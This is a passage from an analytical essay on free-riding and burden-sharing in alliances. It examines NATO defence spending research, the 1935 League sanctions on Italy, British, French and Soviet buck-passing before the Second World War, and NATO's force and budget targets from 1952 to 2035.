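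Other researchers emphasise bargaining and rewards. *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* (E-International Relations, 2023) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether alliances raise military spending, lower it or have no effect, and argues that the outcome depends on what a protector can demand. West Germany became one of NATO's highest spenders even though it hosted about 250,000 American troops, which should have made it feel safe enough to free-ride. In the 1970s, the United States was more successful in pressing South Korea to arm than in pressing Japan, whose economy was 25 times as large. West Germany and South Korea faced an enemy across a land border and feared that the Americans might leave, while Japan was separated from its potential enemies by sea.

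A protector may also accept low military spending from an ally in exchange for bases, a favourable trade agreement or a promise not to build nuclear weapons. The ally then contributes in another form but looks like a free rider in the budget figures. Members may get something in return for contributing, too. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023) conclude that small NATO allies free-rode between 2009 and 2019, but less than expected because of selective incentives, which work much like private by-products.

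Studies of different periods could also disagree because free-riding itself has changed. Vo and Tran (2025), in *Has the Free-Rider Problem Been Improved in NATO?*, used a method that lets the relationship between members' military spending vary over time, and found that free-riding declined markedly after 1975 and fell again after Russia took Crimea in March 2014. They attribute the first decline to the doctrine of flexible response, but NATO had adopted it eight years earlier. Budgets may have been slow to adjust, or the decline may have had another cause.

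*Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future* (Runje and Kotarski, 2026) finds that members' military spending between 1990 and 2019 rose with the size of their economies and their resources. This helps predict budgets but does not test for free-riding, because a free rider may also spend more as it grows richer. Vilnius University's research project *A Quantitative and Causal Analysis of NATO Allies’ Defence Spending* still starts from the premise that scholars disagree on whether and how NATO members free-ride.

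### What counts as a contribution?

Most of these tests measure a state's burden by its military spending. NATO's targets do the same, and have risen from 2 per cent of GDP to 5 per cent, to be met by 2035 (ICDS, *Defence Spending*, 2026). Spending is easy to compare across countries, but it can overstate a state's contribution to the alliance. Jakobsen's *Is European NATO really free-riding?* gives the example of Greece, which spent 2.57 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2016, more than any other European member, mainly because of its conflict with Turkey. Both countries were among the smallest contributors to NATO peacekeeping.

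Denmark spent less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence that year, but Danish and Canadian troops had suffered the highest casualties in Afghanistan relative to the numbers deployed. Germany, France, Italy and Spain were less willing to commit troops to the most dangerous areas. Denmark therefore looks like a free rider when measured by spending but one of the most generous allies when measured by risk. Casualties also depend on luck and equipment, however, and avoidable losses do not increase an ally's contribution.

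Allies' contributions can also be measured by the number of people in uniform. European members' armed forces fell from 0.92 per cent of the population in 1989 to 0.47 per cent in 2015, while American forces started at 0.91 per cent and shrank even faster. By this measure, Europe was not free-riding on the United States. But headcount leaves out the expensive equipment on which the American military relies heavily, and it includes conscripts who can serve only at home and are of little use to an ally. Seventeen of the 26 European members that Jakobsen lists ended conscription at some point between 1989 and 2016, although Lithuania brought it back in 2015. This reduced the headcount but may have left forces that governments could more easily send abroad.

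From the mid-1990s, NATO gave more weight to what members could do with their money, such as supplying well-trained forces and sharing risks. Several low-spending members welcomed this. They may have been right that budgets understated their efforts, but a state that spends little benefits from making that argument whether or not it is true.

A host's contribution through bases is hard to measure because the host both pays for them and benefits from them. By one estimate that Jakobsen cites, Japan has paid more than three-quarters of the cost of the American bases it hosts, Italy 60 per cent and Spain 45 per cent. A host also gives up some control over its own territory. In return, it gets more protection than the treaty alone provides, because an attacker would probably have to fight American troops. Jakobsen also finds that, in surveys, people's willingness to fight for their country was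 low in states with American bases. The bases may have encouraged people to leave the fighting to the Americans, but the hosts include Germany and Italy, where reluctance to fight may have more to do with the Second World War.

Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, add foreign aid and UN peacekeeping to military spending, on the grounds that both can prevent conflicts that would threaten the alliance. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* tries broader measures that include global health and environmental spending. A wider measure is fairer to states that specialise in preventing wars. But Olson and Zeckhauser had already noted that donors often concentrate their aid on past or present colonies, so some of it serves the donor's own interests, as some military spending does.

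### How large and how fast is the effect?

Allies may spend less on defence because the danger has fallen, rather than because they are free-riding. NATO's European members spent an average of 2.68 per cent of GDP on defence in 1989 and 1.46 per cent in 2016, but over that period the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States also reduced the share of GDP it spent on defence. Budgets could rise quickly when the danger returned. Lithuania increased its military spending by 33 per cent in 2015, the year after Russia took Crimea. Allies responded more to how threatening Russia seemed than to how much it spent on its military. Russian military spending had been growing since 2000, yet Latvia cut its own between 2008 and 2011.

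Davidson (2023), in *No ‘free-riding’ here*, argues from the events of 2022 that threats drive European defence spending more than American behaviour does. The United States sent 20,000 more troops to Europe that year and repeated its promise to defend its allies, which should have made free-riding very attractive. But sixteen NATO members spent more than in 2021, in dollars not adjusted for inflation, and twelve spent a larger share of GDP. This is good evidence that allies respond to danger, but it does not show that none of them was free-riding, because an ally's budget can rise and still be smaller than it would have been without its partners' help.

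Kuokštytė and Kuokštis's estimates suggest that allies react much less to their partners' spending than to danger. A member that spends 10 billion dollars a year on defence would cut about 16 million in the first year if all the other allies permanently raised their spending by 10 per cent. The cumulative reduction over 15 years would be between 210 and 310 million. In the two-ally example with incomes of 200 and 150, the smaller ally immediately pays 1.25 per cent less if the larger one pays 1 per cent more. The estimated effect in NATO is at most a quarter as large, even after 15 years.

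A researcher who compared budgets one year apart could easily miss an effect this slow. If the reaction works the same way in reverse, allies are unlikely to fill the gap soon after a protector cuts its spending, unless they also feel more threatened. The estimates come from fairly ordinary budget changes within an existing alliance, so we cannot use them to work out how much West Germany would have spent during the Cold War with no NATO and no American troops on its territory.

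## Why did the states threatened in the 1930s leave the task to each other?

Europe in the 1930s had no equivalent of the United States, which NATO's members could count on to pay for most of their common defence. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany, but none was so much stronger than the others that the task of resisting it clearly fell to that state. Most European states also belonged to the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, whose members had promised to act together against aggression. Italy tested that promise in October 1935 by invading Ethiopia, another member.

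### What Article 16 required

The Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, obliged members to submit serious disputes to arbitration or to the League before fighting. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of these rules committed an act of war against all the others. The other members promised to cut off all trade and finance with it at once and to stop outsiders from dealing with it. This was a restraint commitment that applied only if there was an attack.

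Members promised much less about fighting. The League's Council had to recommend what forces each government should contribute, but governments did not have to follow its recommendations. The Council also normally needed the agreement of every member at the meeting.

Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant made some provision for sanctions that would cost some members more than others. Members agreed to support one another financially to "minimise the loss and inconvenience", to help any member that the aggressor singled out for retaliation, and to let one another's troops cross their territory. But the Covenant set up no fund and gave no formula for dividing the losses, so members had to bargain over them after the war had begun.

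### Who would pay for sanctions on Italy?

The sanctions that took effect on 18 November 1935 were much narrower than Article 16 required. As Ristuccia explains in *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, League members stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also stopped exporting certain materials useful in war to Italy, but only those that came mainly from members. The export ban did not cover coal, oil, pig iron or steel.

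Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, said that fifty of the fifty-six countries had promised to take part in these measures, according to *Common Action*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The boycott of Italian goods looked hard to evade. A London financial paper quoted in the archive's *Efficacy of Trade Ban* estimated that countries outside the sanctions could absorb less than a third of Italy's exports.

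League members struggled to agree on how to share the costs of sanctions. A country that gave up its trade with Italy bore the loss alone, while every member benefited from a stronger rule against aggression. Greece proposed that members compensate those that lost trade, and Romania, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported this. Britain opposed it, as Papers Past's *A Deadlock* reports, and also opposed tariff preferences among members. Britain suggested only that members might import more of one another's goods.

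By the end of October, 32 states were applying the ban on loans and 29 the bans on trade, but only 12 had accepted mutual assistance, according to Papers Past's *Application of Sanctions*. Some of the others may simply have needed more time to pass the necessary laws. Britain had still not ratified the proposal on sharing losses shortly before the sanctions began, according to Time's *the league peace will be made*.

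If Italy had retaliated against League sanctions by force, Britain would probably have suffered the most, because its navy would have done much of the fighting in the Mediterranean. The historian Louis John Smith thinks the League would probably not have imposed sanctions without Britain's lead, but the British government refused any measure likely to start a fight with Italy. In December 1935, people were openly asking whether other members would help if Italy attacked the British fleet. Papers Past's *Mutual Help* also reports a claim that Britain had accepted France's lack of military preparations because preparing would have required a partial mobilisation. According to a chronology on ibiblio, Britain had military agreements with France, Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia by January 1936, and Italy protested against them.

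Britain wanted military support under Article 16 of the League Covenant but resisted the financial support promised in the same paragraph. It now had a naval understanding with Greece, whose request for compensation it had opposed. Each government had a good case for the kind of help it needed. But a small trading country had less reason to risk war for Britain if Britain would not share its trading losses, and Britain had less reason to risk its fleet if its partners might keep their own ships in port.

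### Why was there no oil embargo?

An embargo is close to a weakest-link task, because the target needs only one willing seller with enough to spare. The largest potential seller, the United States, was outside the League. Its Senate had refused to ratify the peace treaty that contained the Covenant, and its separate peace with Germany in 1921 stated that the Covenant did not bind the United States, as the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* notes. Germany and Japan had announced their withdrawal from the League in 1933. The American government discouraged sales of war materials to Italy, but total US exports there in November 1935 were still slightly higher than in the corresponding month cited in Papers Past.

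On 2 November, the League discussed adding oil, coal, pig iron and steel to its sanctions against Italy. It put off the decision until January, then dropped the idea because it would probably not work. In February, a committee of experts examined oil again and concluded that an embargo by the members alone would only make Italy's oil more expensive and harder to get. The committee thought an embargo could succeed if the United States kept its sales to Italy at their normal level from before 1935, rather than selling more to replace what the members had stopped supplying.

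Ristuccia reached a similar conclusion in the early version of his study, but the published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), finds that the embargo could have succeeded if it had included fuel oil and the residues that Italian refineries used, and if the United States had held its exports at peacetime levels. An embargo on coal was less promising because Germany could keep Italian industry supplied.

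An oil embargo also had to begin early, because the experts expected it to take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. If it had begun with the other sanctions in November, it would have reached full effect around the end of February. Britain's new foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed one on 2 March 1936, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Even if they had agreed at once, the embargo would not have taken full effect until June, and the Italian army entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May. Ristuccia also thinks that Italy had enough troops and supplies in Africa from the start to win whatever happened to its trade.

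Mussolini may have been less sure. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* describes him pressing his commander for a quick victory, partly to forestall wider sanctions. Hitler's interpreter wrote in his memoirs that Mussolini later told Hitler such sanctions would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He was surely exaggerating, given how long the experts expected Italy's stocks to last, but even an uncertain embargo might have given him reason to negotiate.

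Fear of wasting the members' sacrifice was a respectable reason to leave oil out of the sanctions, but Britain and France also still hoped for Italian help against Germany. Porch (2022) writes in *France in the Age of Total War* that the French foreign minister, Pierre Laval, feared that sanctions would push Mussolini towards Hitler. In December 1935 Laval and Hoare proposed to make peace by giving Italy part of Ethiopia, but an outcry in Britain ended the plan. It was a clear case of burden-shifting, since Ethiopia would have had to give up land for the peace.

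Some of France's reluctance can also be explained without free-riding, because Laval feared that the sanctions themselves would increase the danger to France. Eden answered by threatening to withdraw the military commitments Britain had made to France under the Locarno agreement of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western borders. On 7 March 1936, five days after Eden proposed an oil embargo, Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany next to France where the peace settlement had banned German forces.

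### How did each state respond to Germany?

German power had already been growing openly. Poland had signed a pact with Germany in 1934. In 1935 Germany brought back conscription and announced that it had an air force, and Britain negotiated a naval treaty that allowed Germany a larger fleet. The Rhineland mattered more to France than these steps, because France could threaten Germany on behalf of its eastern allies only while the Rhineland was open to invasion.

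France's foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to lead the resistance to Germany. Britain did not take it, and France did not act alone. Porch reports that French military intelligence considered the French army superior to Germany's, but that the army's commander, Maurice Gamelin, apparently did not tell his political superiors. The army staff also put German strength at 295,000 by including police, labour corps and Nazi paramilitaries. Gamelin told the government that any response would require total mobilisation, which he knew the government did not want. But an invasion could have failed by rallying the German public behind Hitler.

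**Belgium** gave up its military alliance with France later that year. King Leopold feared that a war would split a country already divided by language. Neutrality also let Belgium avoid the burdens of an alliance without losing all its protection. Britain wanted to keep German bombers away from Belgian airfields, and France wanted to stop a German army from marching through Belgium again, so both were likely to defend it anyway. But neutrality made it harder for them to plan that defence with the Belgians before an attack.

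Britain followed a policy of "limited liability", under which it would send few or no troops to the continent. It spent its defence budget mainly on the navy and air force. Neville Chamberlain, who controlled the budget until he became prime minister in 1937, fiercely opposed a large expansion of the army. He expected France's fortifications to hold and a long blockade to wear Germany down. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war minister, even argued that Britain should announce irrevocably that it would never send an army. France would then have to extend its fortifications to the sea and could no longer hope to draw Britain into defending Belgium.

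France was trying to shift the burden to Britain through its choice of where to fight. It had built the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along its border with Germany, but left the route through Belgium open. According to Christensen and Snyder, French leaders feared that if they closed it, Britain would feel safe enough to leave France to defend itself. A study of military budgets might not have revealed this free-riding at all, because the left-wing government that took office in 1936 spent heavily on aircraft and tanks.

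Gamelin adjusted his forecasts to his audience. In September 1938, when Germany was threatening Czechoslovakia, he warned French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be a modern version of the Somme, one of the bloodiest battles of the First World War. But he told Chamberlain that a joint British and French offensive was sure to succeed. Alexander Cadogan, a senior British diplomat, suspected that France planned only a token attack to bring Britain in, and would then retire behind the Maginot Line and wait for a British army.

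Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border region rather than fight for the country. In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of the rest. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, and they declared war when Germany attacked it in September. Christensen and Snyder's figures show how much the military position had changed by then.

| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
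|---|---|---|
| German divisions in the west | 8 | 35, of which 7 were first-line |
| Bunkers in Germany's western defences | 517 | 11,283 |
| France's main ally in the east | Czechoslovakia, with 34 divisions | Poland |
| Britain's offer to France | No help in a war over Czechoslovakia | A guarantee to Poland and an army for France |
| France's decision | Stay out | Declare war |

In 1938 France would have had an advantage of about seven to one in the west while the bulk of the German army was attacking Czechoslovakia. A year later it had lost both that advantage and the Czech army as an ally. France went to war in 1939 despite its weaker position because Britain was now prepared to send troops, though they were due only about six months into the war. Britain and France did not expect to save Poland, but they expected Germany to need months to defeat it, which would give the two allies time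 to prepare in the west.

The Soviet Union tried to leave the fighting to France. The two countries had signed a mutual assistance pact in 1935, but it had no binding military clauses. In the Czech crisis, the Soviet Union promised help only if France fought too. This promise carried little risk because the Soviet Union bordered neither Czechoslovakia nor Germany and its troops could cross Romania only on a few railway lines, while the French army would have faced the Germans at once. In March 1939 Stalin warned that he would not fight other countries' wars for them, and in August he signed a non-aggression pact with Hitler.

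The British and French guarantee to Poland had made that choice easier for Stalin, because it meant that Hitler would probably have to fight France next if he took Poland. Stalin had also long wanted to enter any European war last. In 1925 he told his party that the Soviet Union should hold back until it could "throw the decisive weight into the scales".

### Why did the same states act so differently in 1914?

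Britain, France and Russia faced a powerful Germany before the First World War, and France and Russia formed a close alliance. Christensen and Snyder wanted to explain why the three states instead left the task of stopping Germany to each other in the 1930s. They started from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which argues that states are prone to two errors when there are several great powers. They may follow a reckless ally into war because they need it for their own security, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging, or they may pass the buck by leaving a threat for another state to confront. Waltz thought that two superpowers would make neither error, because each could survive without its allies and no third state would be strong enough to confront the other superpower.

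Waltz's theory does not predict which error states will make. Christensen and Snyder argue that this depends on whether governments think attack or defence is easier. If defence seems easier, a state can expect a threatened neighbour to hold out without help, or at least to exhaust the attacker while the state keeps its own army intact. If attack seems easier, the neighbour may collapse in weeks and leave the state to face a stronger enemy alone, so the state has to promise help in advance and send it immediately.

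Russia before 1914 provides their best evidence. In 1910 Russian generals thought that Germany would send its main force against Russia if a war began in the Balkans, yet they resisted a closer commitment to France. Soon afterwards they came to believe that Germany would almost certainly attack France first. Russia then moved closer to France, because its generals feared that the French could lose quickly and leave Germany free to turn east. If states formed alliances only when they expected to be the next target, Russia should have drawn back instead.

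In August 1914, Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. It lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg, but Germany moved two corps east, which may have helped the French a little at the Marne. France had also been willing to take risks for Russia. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, the French war minister complained to a Russian officer that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria.

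Britain fits the pattern too, because the sea protected it in both periods. In 1914 it at first sent only a small expeditionary force and left much of the fighting on land to France and Russia. It abandoned this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion.

Governments expected quick victories in 1914 and got trench warfare, so in the 1930s they expected more trenches, but German tanks defeated France in six weeks. Christensen and Snyder note that in the 1880s the belief that defence was strong helped deter Germany from attacking anyone, because each of its opponents looked hard to conquer. The same belief was dangerous in the 1930s because Hitler was more optimistic about attack than the states that hoped to stop him.

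### Did generals and politicians choose the theory that suited them?

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), on which Christensen and Snyder build, explains where such beliefs came from. Armies tend to favour the offensive when civilians do not control them, partly because attacking lets them fight to their own plan. Before 1914, generals had much freedom and persuaded governments that attack would succeed. In the 1930s, civilians had more control and a strong interest in avoiding another land war. Posen adds that states expected defence to be long and costly, so each wanted its allies to bear the burden.

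Posen's account explains the contrast with 1914 better than it explains France in the 1930s. French soldiers and politicians broadly agreed on a defensive policy, and General Gamelin supplied arguments against attacking. The generals may simply have learned the same lesson from trench warfare as everyone else.

It is also hard to tell whether beliefs about defence caused the buck-passing or served as an excuse for it. Christensen and Snyder concede that in France the wish to pass the buck often shaped the military estimates. Gamelin rated Germany's fortifications highly but predicted that the Germans would easily overrun Czechoslovakia's, which were much more complete. The British writer Basil Liddell Hart, an influential advocate of limited liability, adopted the policy before he worked out the military theory that justified it.

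Christensen and Snyder reply that France did not simply look for excuses to avoid fighting. If it had, it could have refused to guarantee Poland and hoped that Hitler would go on to attack the Soviet Union. It accepted war because it thought France and Britain could hold Germany off together. Their argument is convincing for that decision but weaker for the earlier ones, because the beliefs France expressed then changed with the listener and so cannot explain much of its policy.

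### Were the states buying time?

Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that Britain was delaying the task until its forces were stronger, not hoping to escape it. Trubowitz and Harris (2014), in *When states appease*, place this among several accounts of appeasement, which they define as making concessions to buy off a possible aggressor. A government that is buying time, unlike one that is passing the buck, expects to face the threat itself.

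How Britain used the time helps to distinguish the two. Chamberlain overestimated German bombing at the time of Munich, and afterwards moved money from bombers to fighters. By the middle of 1939 he thought that a German air attack on Britain would probably fail. This is good evidence that Britain was delaying war to build up its air defences, but his confidence in them came after the guarantee to Poland, so it can't fully explain why he gave it.

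The argument is much weaker for land forces. A government preparing to fight Germany on the continent would have started building an army early, but Britain did not seriously start until 1939. It therefore spent first on forces that protected Britain and left France to supply the forces that protected both countries. In the joint-product model, a government behaves this way when it pays for private benefits and tries to free-ride on the rest.

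Germany also used the year after Munich to finish most of its western defences and take over Czechoslovakia's arms industry and army equipment. Chamberlain may still have sincerely believed that Britain would gain more from waiting. But even if he did, buying time shifted the burden to Czechoslovakia, which lost territory and then its independence.

### Weakness, money and domestic politics

Britain had reason to feel weak. In December 1937 its military chiefs warned that it could not fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once and needed more allies or fewer enemies. In *Failure of the Light*, Graham (2019) argues that an alliance with France and the United States was not realistic, because the three countries had failed to cooperate for years and British intelligence saw serious weaknesses in both partners. He concludes that this clears Chamberlain of blame.

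Weakness alone does not explain how the states used the strength they had. France was weaker than Germany before 1914 too, but that made it hold more closely to its alliance with Russia. France was also stronger on the western front in 1938 than in 1939, yet it did not go to war until 1939. French leaders may have underestimated their strength, since their intelligence service often overestimated German preparations, but that would be misjudgement rather than weakness.

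The British government was short of money, but it chose how to spend what it had. The cabinet agreed in 1936 that rearmament should not restrict social services. Officials thought that higher taxes could bring back the depression, and that arms orders would draw workers and materials away from export industries. These were real drawbacks, but every government that contributes to a common defence has to give up something else. The shortage of money helps explain why Britain rearmed slowly, but not why it put its army last.

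Other scholars explain policy by the interests of the government's supporters. Trubowitz and Harris cite Kevin Narizny (2003) as one of several who trace British policy to domestic economic interests. Another account emphasises the City of London's financial ties with Germany. Trubowitz and Harris argue that Chamberlain faced a growing foreign threat while his party and voters wanted him to spend at home.

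Domestic interests may well explain why Britain's commitment was so low at first, but they explain less well why it promised to defend Poland in March 1939, six months after refusing to fight for Czechoslovakia. The prime minister, his party and the bankers were the same. But Hitler had since occupied land that was not German-speaking, and the British military chiefs now feared France might give up without firmer support.

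### Could anyone have worked with the Soviet Union?

British and French conservatives distrusted the Soviet Union, with some reason. Stalin was having many of his own diplomats arrested and killed, and his purge of the army made the Soviet Union a doubtful ally. But distrust of the Soviet system cannot be the whole explanation, because republican France had allied with the Russian tsar before 1914. Porch also reports a view that Stalin had no interest in collective security and wanted to overturn the peace settlement himself.

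Poland was a more practical obstacle, because Soviet troops had to cross Poland or Romania to reach the Germans and the Polish government refused to let them in. Article 16 required members to give passage to one another's forces, but Poland had reason to fear a Soviet army on its soil. Because of its refusal, the Soviet Union could offer to help Czechoslovakia with little risk of having to fight, and Britain and France could doubt the offer without having to test it. Trubowitz and Harris note that Britain did not use all its diplomatic influence to persuade the Poles.

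Christensen and Snyder think the lack of a Soviet-German border mattered little, because Stalin still did not fight once the two countries shared one after September 1939. This is a weak test, because by then he had made a pact with Hitler and taken eastern Poland as part of the bargain. We cannot infer from his conduct in 1939 what he would have done earlier if Poland had opened its border and France had promised to attack.

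### What separates buck-passing from weakness and misjudgement?

The clearest evidence of buck-passing is a government trying to make another state contribute more to defence. France left the Belgian route open to draw in a British army, while Hore-Belisha, Britain's war secretary, wanted to rule out sending one so that France would build more fortifications. A state that was merely weak would have wanted a partner's help, but it would have had no reason to turn down a cheap way of making itself safer. The two plans worked against each other, and neither government got the defence it wanted.

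France's change between 1938 and 1939 is more ambiguous. A free rider would have cut back once Britain committed itself, but France did more. It may have needed assurance that it would not have to fight alone, like the owners of the dyke who will build only if their neighbours do. But France could have needed that assurance and still tried to make Britain's share as large as possible.

Stalin's surprise at France's collapse in 1940 suggests that he had misjudged its strength. He asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" He had planned to let Germany and the West exhaust each other, and he had believed that France could hold out. His policy was still buck-passing, because this mistaken belief was why he thought it safe. By 1941, 40 per cent of German steel came from outside the country's 1937 borders, and Hitler used this larger industrial base to attack the Soviet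 Union.

Britain's misjudgement was easier to avoid. In early 1938 Robert Vansittart, a senior diplomat, wrote that British policy depended on France holding two or three fronts without a British army and on the war being long. He was sure that both assumptions would prove false. Chamberlain had heard the opposing case but preferred the view that required the smallest British army.

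## Why did NATO members miss the goals they had agreed?

The governments threatened by Germany in the 1930s never settled how much each would contribute, but NATO's members have adopted four main numerical targets for their forces or budgets since founding the alliance in 1949. They missed the first three, and the fourth runs until 2035.

| Agreed | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, 1952 | 42 ready divisions and 48 in reserve | End of 1954 | NATO began lowering its goals in April 1953 |
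| 1977–78 | Military budgets growing by 3% a year after inflation | Every year | None of the four largest European allies did well |
| Wales, 2014 | 2% of GDP for defence | 2024 | 7 of 29 members met it in 2022, and 28 of 31 in 2025 |
| The Hague, 2025 | 5% of GDP: 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for related spending | 2035 | Five members will exceed 3.5% in 2026, on NATO's estimates |

### Divisions without equipment

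NATO had about 12 divisions at the end of 1949, according to *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* by Ismay, the alliance's first secretary general. He warned against relying on such counts, since a division could have anything from 10,000 to 25,000 men. The Korean War then made a Soviet attack on Europe seem much more likely. In February 1952 ministers meeting in Lisbon agreed to have 90 divisions by the end of 1954, more than half of them reserves that could mobilise within thirty days. A committee had designed the plan to reconcile what the generals wanted with what governments could afford. But the plan's economic assumptions were too optimistic, as Duffield explains in *Lisbon Agreement on NATO Force Levels*.

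NATO met its goal of 25 ready divisions by the end of 1952, but had only 20 of the roughly 29 reserve divisions it wanted. Many units were less ready than planned and lacked equipment, supplies and support troops. Governments had raised fighting units, which were easy to count, faster than the support needed to keep them in the field. Two members held no reserve training in 1953 because they could not afford it. That April, NATO cut its year-end goal from about 72 divisions to 57.

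The plan set the number of divisions but not who would pay to equip them. In *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Lovett)* (1952), a State Department letter written four months after the Lisbon meeting, American officials estimated that the European forces would need major equipment worth 33.7 billion dollars between 1952 and 1954. European governments would buy 9.5 billion of it, and American aid already approved or authorised would cover another 10.4 billion, leaving nearly 14 billion unfunded.

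European governments knew that the plan would work only if the United States filled almost the whole gap. American officials feared that their allies would take an endorsement of the goals as a promise to pay. They also thought such an unrealistic plan would discourage serious negotiation about what each country could do. This looks like free-riding, because each European government could wait for the Americans. But according to the letter, without much more American help the Europeans could reach the goals only by mobilising almost completely, so much of the shortfall came from incapacity.

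By the end of 1953 the alliance also had reason to think it needed fewer divisions. President Eisenhower's government had decided to rely more on nuclear weapons, which were cheaper than large armies, and was cutting its military budget. Planners had planned for a war starting in 1954, a date Ismay calls "purely academic", but ministers now prepared for a threat that might last many years. Time's *NATO Atomic Strategy* reported that land forces were about 30 per cent below the old goal, and that NATO had trimmed its targets until it seemed to have met them. It added that planners now considered the existing army, with the West German divisions still to come, large enough to slow a surprise attack.

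The Lisbon goal was probably too high for the strategy NATO later adopted. But that strategy depended mainly on American bombers, which protected the allies whether or not they paid. European governments saved money on their armies and relied even more on the United States for their safety.

### Offset payments and the Mansfield votes

In 1954 the United States promised to keep a large force in Germany for as long as necessary. This reassured the allies but also gave them less reason to pay for American troops who were going to stay anyway. Over the next twenty years American politicians tried two ways to recover some of the cost.

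American troops in West Germany spent dollars in the local economy, and by 1960 the outflow was worrying the US Treasury, so the United States asked West Germany for money. From 1961 West Germany agreed to send the dollars back by buying American weapons, at about 700 million dollars a year. These offset payments helped the American balance of payments, but they did not shift much of the burden, because American taxpayers still paid for the troops and West Germany received weapons for its money.

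In 1966 the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, was short of revenue and asked for more time to make the payments due under the offset agreement with the United States. President Johnson insisted on full payment, and Erhard's government fell later that year. In 1967 West Germany's central bank agreed to buy 500 million dollars of US government bonds. This contributed even less, because the bonds were a loan that the United States would have to repay. The offset agreements ended in the mid-1970s.

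The other way to press the allies was to threaten to withdraw American troops. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, thought that a prosperous Europe should do more to defend itself, and from 1966 he proposed bringing many of the troops home. In May 1971 the Senate voted 61 to 36 against his amendment to halve the American force in Europe, then about 300,000. In September 1973 it voted 49 to 46 to cut American land forces abroad by 40 per cent, but reversed the decision the same day by 51 to 44.

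Successive presidents opposed Mansfield, but his proposals could help them in negotiations with the allies. E-International Relations explains that a threat to abandon an ally is more persuasive when the protector faces pressure at home to reduce its commitments. A president could tell the allies that he wanted to stay but that Congress might not let him. Each time the Senate rejected one of Mansfield's proposals, this argument became weaker, because the allies had more reason to expect the troops to stay.

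### Why did the United States not press harder?

The United States also had reason to limit its pressure on allies, because of what the political scientist Brian Blankenship calls the burden-sharing dilemma. An ally that builds strong forces can contribute more to the common defence, but it also needs its protector less and can more easily act independently. Both the potential gain and this risk are greatest when the protector presses its largest allies. According to E-International Relations, a powerful shared enemy makes the protector less reluctant to press but never removes the dilemma.

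The United States wanted West German divisions, but neither it nor West Germany's neighbours wanted a Germany that could act alone. In the 1954 agreements, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or to create a general staff, and it gave NATO's commander operational control of its forces in wartime. An ally that accepts limits like these depends on its protector partly because the protector wanted it to, so it is hardly fair to call all of that dependence free-riding.

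Threats to leave are also risky because an enemy may believe them. If the Soviet Union had concluded that American troops were about to go home, the allies would have been in more danger even if they then raised their budgets. The threat could work best on frightened allies, such as West Germany, but bluffing might also be most dangerous there.

The dilemma may matter less now. The US government wants the European allies to take primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defence, according to The Straits Times' *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* (2026). A protector that really wants this has less reason to fear its allies' independence, so it can press them harder. But allies who pay for their own defence may be less willing to follow its lead elsewhere.

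### Three per cent a year

In 1977 NATO's defence ministers agreed to increase military spending by about 3 per cent a year after inflation, and their heads of government endorsed this in 1978. The governments also adopted a long list of joint improvements. But only their parliaments could grant the money they had promised, as US President Carter acknowledged when he told the other leaders that democracies "cannot bind our people by fiat".

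The CIA later judged that Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had all done poorly against the goal, as had most of the smaller allies. Advanced weapons were becoming much more expensive, and European voters consistently preferred cutting defence to cutting social programmes. Governments also had trouble forecasting inflation. If a parliament expected prices to rise by 6 per cent, it would need to increase the military budget by 9.2 per cent to achieve 3 per cent real growth. If prices then rose by 10 per cent, the budget would shrink by about 0.7 per cent in real terms, even though the government had budgeted for the promised growth.

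Meeting the goal also showed little about how fairly the members shared the burden. A state that spent 2 per cent of its income on defence and one that spent 5 per cent could both meet it every year, but if their economies grew at the same rate, the second would still spend two and a half times as much relative to its income. The members didn't treat the figure as binding either. They renewed it in May 1981 as "formula guidance", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US gets NATO allies' commitment on defense spending*, while the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, interpreted it as a minimum.

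NATO's planning system did little to turn the joint goals into national decisions. Since the early 1950s, each government had answered the same questions about its forces every year, and NATO had shown the answers to all the others, so members could see one another's shortfalls. But in 1979 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, listed criticisms that the system had too many goals and too little monitoring, and that national plans determined the alliance's force goals when the goals should have determined the plans. Some of the problems in the new programme were ones that ministers had promised to prioritise nearly ten years earlier.

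American complaints about unequal burdens grew in the 1980s, partly because the United States was spending more. The US Congressional Budget Office found that the American burden grew moderately between 1980 and 1985, while allied spending was steadier. It also reported a Pentagon comparison in which richer countries were expected to contribute more. By that measure, the United States contributed about 20 per cent more than its fair share.

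The allies also contributed things that budgets left out or undervalued. According to NATO, in 1951 alone France, Denmark, Iceland and Portugal made agreements that gave American forces bases or other rights on their territory, including seven bases in French Morocco and airfields in the Azores. Many European armies also relied on conscripts, who were paid much less than they could have earned elsewhere. This kept military budgets down by shifting part of the cost to the conscripts. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and then had to pay enough to attract volunteers.

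These contributions were real, but they probably did not close the gap. When CBO estimated some of the uncounted costs for West Germany, the comparison with the United States hardly changed. West Germany should have been a favourable case for the allies, since it had a conscript army and hosted more American troops than any other European country. But a full count would also have had to put a value on the risk of living where the war would probably have been fought.

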